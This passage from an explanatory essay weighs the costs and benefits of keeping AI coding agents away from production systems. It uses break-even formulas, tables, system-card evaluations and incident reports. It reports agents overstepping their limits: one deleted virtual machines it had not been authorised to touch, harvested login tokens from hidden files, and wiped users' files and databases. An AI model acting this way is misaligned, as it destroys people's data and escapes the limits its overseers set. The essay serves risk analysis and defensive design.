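If the shop makes a backup every night and receives 5,000 orders a day, a deletion at a random time would erase, on average, about 2,500 orders received since the last backup. The shop could rebuild some of them from the payment provider's records, as Crane did, but a charge may not show which products the customer ordered. More frequent backups would reduce this loss, but restoring a backup can't make a record private again after an agent has disclosed it.

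## When separation is worth its cost

Separating agents from production makes them less likely to destroy something a team needs, while backups and delayed deletion reduce what the team loses if they do. Separation costs money because someone has to maintain the copies of production, and some tasks go wrong when a copy is inaccurate. To judge whether separation is worth the price, a team needs to know how often agents do damage and how much an accident costs.

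### What AI companies report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in July 2026, describes a test that adds a user's own changes and data to the working files and checks whether a model can finish a coding task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for the older GPT-5.5 and 0.73 for Luna, a smaller version of GPT-5.6. If these scores are shares of tasks, Sol overwrote something in about one task in six. The rate in ordinary work should be far lower, because the testers deliberately put the data in the model's way. OpenAI gave earlier models extra cautionary instructions but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, so the instructions may explain part of GPT-5.5's lead over Sol.

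OpenAI also estimated how the models behave in its own staff's work. It took real coding sessions, cut them off partway, and had Sol and GPT-5.5 continue from the same point. Another model imitated the tools' responses, so the continuations had no real effects. A monitor rated each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol reached this level more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. The increase was similar when staff used Sol for real work, so the simulation had predicted it fairly well.

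A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working folders. Blocking all deletions would also have blocked the legitimate request, but a credential limited to the three named machines would have prevented the mistake. In another case, to restart a stalled job, Sol searched hidden files for login tokens and copied them to a different machine. OpenAI suspects Sol does such things more often partly because it is more persistent, especially when its instructions stress persistence. The chance of damage therefore depends on both the model and how a team runs it.

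The blogger eido-askayo (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier analysis put level 3 behaviour at 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. A team needs to know the chance that an agent will damage production during a task. The reported rate is close to that but not the same, because level 3 also covers actions such as uploading code to an unapproved service, and the sessions came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work may differ from other people's. OpenAI has since revised the levels, so the 0.01% can't serve as a baseline for Sol.

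Reports on newer models have similar limits. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly less likely" than Sol to take destructive actions in tests of browsing and office work, but a team can't work out how many accidents to expect from a relative improvement alone. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* puts the rate of attempted destructive behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos at 0.3% in one test. That is 30 times the rate reported for GPT-5.5, but the test focused on destructive actions and would probably produce more of them than a sample of everyday sessions.

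OpenAI was vaguer about the files that GPT-5.6 deleted in July. The statement that Willison (2026) quotes refers to "a handful of reports", and The Decoder reports that the company calls such deletions extremely rare. Most of the affected users were working without a sandbox and had turned off auto review, which checks for high-risk actions and rejects them. Their risk was therefore probably higher than other users', but we can't tell how much higher without knowing how many tasks each group ran.

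### Counting accidents

Collections of incidents have the same gap. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for the data security company Cyera, draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the results by hand, and accepted 344 as cases of damage relevant to companies, including 188 with no outside attacker. In 65 cases, an agent deleted data or code.

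The figure of 188 is less precise than it looks. Halamish and Tokarev describe the cases in two different ways, as harm to organisations with no attacker involved and as incidents in corporate production systems. Their categories add up to 218. Some of their examples have little to do with production, such as robotaxis that stranded their passengers and an agent that wiped much of one user's Windows drive. They also attribute two AWS outages to AI tools, which Amazon disputes. Cyera has an interest in a large count, since its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes a product that addresses this risk.

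Even an exact count of accidents wouldn't give a rate without the number of tasks. If agents carried out 10 million comparable tasks in that period, 188 accidents would mean about one accident in 53,000 tasks. If they carried out a billion, it would be one in 5.3 million. Halamish and Tokarev also believe that the public cases are only a fraction of the total. If one accident in 50 becomes public, the two rates rise to about one in 1,100 and one in 106,000. The highest of these estimates is 5,000 times the lowest.

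For the same reason, a rising count doesn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp increase from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If companies ran ten times as many tasks and each was as safe as before, they would have ten times as many accidents. The OECD entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, which an AI system wrote, lists the kinds of people affected and the types of harm, but not the number of tasks.

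Early reports can also be misleading about the size of a loss. According to dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss*, Codex deleted almost all of a developer's 3 terabytes of stored files, but the data was later recovered. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although its hosting company had recovered it. They also list three bills of $47,000 each from agents stuck in loops. Keeping those agents out of production might not have prevented the bills, because an agent can run up such a bill from a sandbox.

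### The deleted television season

Anyone counting accidents also has to decide whether an agent caused each one. In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the whole season. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* notes that Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous.

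TV4's account changed as reporters asked more questions. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the channel blamed a technical fault and at first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. TV4's programme director then denied that an agent had acted independently and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backups had failed. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* points out that the programme director ruled out an independent agent while also saying it wasn't clear what had happened.

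Aftonbladet's sources and TV4 could both be partly right. If an employee gave an agent a careless instruction and permission to delete files, one investigator might call the deletion human error and another might call it damage caused by an agent. Amazon and the Financial Times had a similar disagreement about Kiro. But if an employee deleted the episodes by hand, barring agents from the server would not have prevented the loss. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so nobody outside can tell which happened.

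The cost is easier to estimate than the cause. The original footage survived, but Aftonbladet reported that several hundred days of work were lost. If the editors need 400 working days at $500 a day, replacing the season will cost $200,000, plus whatever the delay costs TV4.

### A break-even rule

A team can still compare the costs and benefits of separation, as long as it treats the uncertain numbers as assumptions. Separation pays when the losses it prevents in a month exceed what it costs in that month:

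**n × p × q × L > n × b + C**

The left side is the number of tasks multiplied by the chance that each does damage, the share of damage that separation prevents, and the average loss. The right side is the usefulness that the tasks lose plus the upkeep of the copies. The values in the table below are illustrative. The last column shows the value of each input at which the two sides would be equal, with the other inputs unchanged.

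| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | Tasks a month | 2,000 | 250 |
| *p* | Chance of a damaging action per task, with production access | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 29,000 |
| *q* | Share of the damage that separation prevents | 0.8 | 0.275 |
| *L* | Average loss per accident, after recovery | $200,000 | $68,750 |
| *b* | Usefulness lost per task | $4 | $14.50 |
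| *C* | Monthly upkeep of the copies | $3,000 | $24,000 |

With these values, an agent with production access would cause an accident about once every five months. Separation would prevent an average of $32,000 in losses a month. It would cost $8,000 a month in lost usefulness and $3,000 in upkeep, so the team would come out $21,000 a month ahead.

If an accident cost only $2,000, separation would prevent $320 in losses a month but still cost $11,000. Running more tasks wouldn't help, because separation would save only 16 cents per task and make each task $4 less useful. In the original example, it saves $16 per task, so it is worthwhile once the team runs enough tasks to cover the fixed upkeep.

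The value of *q* is below 1 because separation sometimes fails, as it did at PocketOS, and because people release agents' faulty code into production. *b* is hard to measure because no study has compared the same agent with and without production access. A team can make a first estimate from its own repair work. If isolation spoils one task in 20 and a programmer spends $80 worth of time fixing each one, *b* is $4.

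The chance of damage is harder still to estimate from experience. To be 95% confident that *p* is below the break-even rate of one in 29,000, a team would need about 87,000 tasks in a row without damage. At 2,000 tasks a month, that would take more than three and a half years, and the team would probably change models several times in that period. The team could learn sooner from near misses in staging, such as attempts to use a credential the task didn't require, because these probably happen more often than actual damage.

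A team should also check whether it can reduce *L* cheaply. Suppose a backup service costs $1,000 a month and cuts the average loss from $200,000 to $50,000. Without separation, the backups would reduce expected losses from $40,000 to $10,000 a month. Adding separation would then prevent only $8,000 in losses a month, less than its $11,000 cost. But backups don't reduce losses from damage they can't repair, such as sent emails and leaked addresses.

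### The price of read-only access

The same method can compare full separation with read-only access to production. Suppose the loss of usefulness under read-only access is 30% as large as under separation, or $1.20 a task, because the agent can see live records but can't change them. Suppose read-only access also prevents the same share of damage as separation and requires no copies. But the agent sees customers' data, and the team puts the expected cost of a leak at $5,000 a month.

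| Monthly amount | Full separation | Read-only access |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Usefulness lost | $8,000 | $2,400 |
| Upkeep of copies | $3,000 | $0 |
| Expected data exposure | $0 | $5,000 |
| Net gain over full access | $21,000 | $24,600 |

If the expected cost of exposure is $5,000 a month, read-only access is $3,600 a month cheaper than full separation. Full separation becomes the better choice once that expected cost exceeds $8,600 a month. If a leak would cost $1 million, $5,000 a month corresponds to about a 6% chance of a leak each year and $8,600 to about 10%, and few teams could estimate their risk precisely enough to tell the two apart.

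The other assumptions matter just as much. A team whose agents write code will probably still need a copy for testing changes. If it keeps paying the $3,000, the advantage of read-only access shrinks to $600. The comparison also depends on the read-only restriction working. If a fault like the one in Neon's server reduced the share of damage prevented from 80% to 70%, the net gain would fall to $20,600, slightly below that of full separation. But full separation also risks exposing customer data if the team fills staging with unmasked records.

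### Losses a firm can't survive

A rare large loss and many small ones can have the same average, but one large loss can put a small company out of business. Suppose a firm gives its agents only 100 tasks a month and the other values stay the same. Separation prevents $1,600 a month in expected losses and costs $3,400, so by the break-even rule the firm should do without it. But separation also lowers the firm's chance of at least one $200,000 accident in a year from about 11% to about 2%. A firm with $150,000 in the bank might sensibly pay the extra $1,800 a month, as it would for fire insurance.

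Rare disasters can also make a team underestimate the average loss. Imagine that 99 accidents in 100 cost $2,000 and the other costs $19.8 million, for an average of about $200,000. After 30 accidents, there is a 74% chance that a team has seen only small ones. In that case, it would wrongly conclude that separation wasn't worth buying. Ang and colleagues argue that an agent's environment should limit the consequences of failure as well as increase the benefits of automation. Their argument is strongest for losses like these, because a firm can't learn how bad they are by waiting for one.

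### Harm to customers

A company's own accounts also leave out some of the people who bear the loss. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes PocketOS's founder as saying that every rental firm he served was doing "emergency manual work" after the deletion. Neither those firms nor the customers waiting for cars had chosen to give an agent access to the database.

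Leaving out customers' losses can reverse the result. If an accident costs a company $50,000 and its customers $100,000, separation saves the company $8,000 a month in the worked example, less than its $11,000 cost. If the customers' losses count too, separation saves $24,000. A company that looks only at its own accounts would give the agent access, and its customers would bear most of the risk. The simplest correction is to include their losses in *L*. This is difficult for a leaked home address, which might do one customer no harm and put another in danger.

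### Many agents with the same fault

The break-even rule treats accidents the same whether they happen one at a time or together. When GPT-5.6 deleted people's home folders, the same mistake occurred on several unconnected machines because the users were running the same model in the same mode. Similarly, a company that runs ten services with the same agent might have no accidents for four years and then ten in a week, instead of one every five months. The average would be about the same, but engineers who can restore one service in a day may be overwhelmed by ten.

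A new model can also change the risk quickly. Sol took unwanted actions more often than the older GPT-5.5, so a clean record with GPT-5.5 would have been weak evidence about Sol. Fixes can spread just as quickly. Renascence reports, citing The Decoder, that OpenAI changed Codex to make deletion commands check their target before running, which should reduce the risk for everyone using the updated version. A company can reduce the danger of a shared fault by introducing a new model in one service first and waiting before updating the others.

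### Four applications

The table below applies the rule to four kinds of work. These inputs are also illustrative, with separation assumed to prevent 80% of the damage in every case.

| | Hobby project | Schema changes | Payment system | Live outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 40 | 20 | 200 | 2 |
| Chance of damage per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss per accident | $500 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
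| Usefulness lost per task | $0.50 | $10 | $15 | $2,000 |
| Upkeep of copies | $0 | $20 | $3,000 | $0 |
| **Losses prevented a month** | **$1.60** | **$1,600** | **$8,000** | **$320** |
| **Cost of separation a month** | **$20** | **$220** | **$6,000** | **$4,000** |

For the hobby project, separation costs more than it saves. If the agent destroyed the site, the owner would lose a weekend rebuilding it, so a nightly backup that the agent can't reach is a better use of time. If the hosting company provides a separate development database, as Replit now does, separation may be convenient enough to cost less than four cents a task, which would make it worthwhile even here. The owner should also reconsider if strangers have accounts on the site, because they would share the loss.

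For schema changes, separation should prevent losses of about seven times its cost. The chance of damage is higher because the agent uses tools that can empty a database, as happened with Claude Opus 5. The cost is low because a database branch supplies most of what the task needs. Even if approved migrations still caused half of the damage that separation should prevent, separation would prevent $800 in losses for $220. The finished migration must eventually run on production, so a person should approve it and another service should apply it.

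The payment system is a closer case. Separation costs $6,000 and prevents $8,000 in losses, but if an accident cost less than $375,000, access would be the better choice under the rule. The harm to customers is a better reason to keep the agent out. A faulty retry could charge thousands of people twice before anyone noticed, and some might miss a rent payment while waiting for their refund. The agent can do most of the work with the provider's test account. If it has to investigate an old payment, the team can give it a short-lived credential that reads only that transaction. Banks and insurers in the European Union have less choice, because the law requires them to separate development from production.

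In a live outage, delay makes separation expensive. Suppose the shop loses $100 a minute while its site is down, and a fully isolated agent adds 20 minutes to each outage because someone has to export the logs and carry out the repair. With two outages a month, separation would cost an extra $4,000 and prevent $320 in losses. Even if the chance of damage were one in 100, it would prevent only $3,200 in losses. The team should at least let the agent read the live logs and measurements.

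Whether the agent should also make repairs depends on the repair. Suppose asking a person for approval takes three minutes, which costs $300, and would prevent 80% of harmful mistakes. If a bad restart costs $5,000, approval is worthwhile only when more than 7.5% of restarts would do harm. Sruthi and colleagues recorded harm from 2.6% of engineers' experimental changes during outages, so if the agent is about as careful, it can restart a server without asking. For a step that could delete $200,000 worth of data, approval is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake exceeds about one in 530. The agents tested on SREGym's simulated outages failed to diagnose more than a quarter of the faults, so a person should approve any repair that deletes data.
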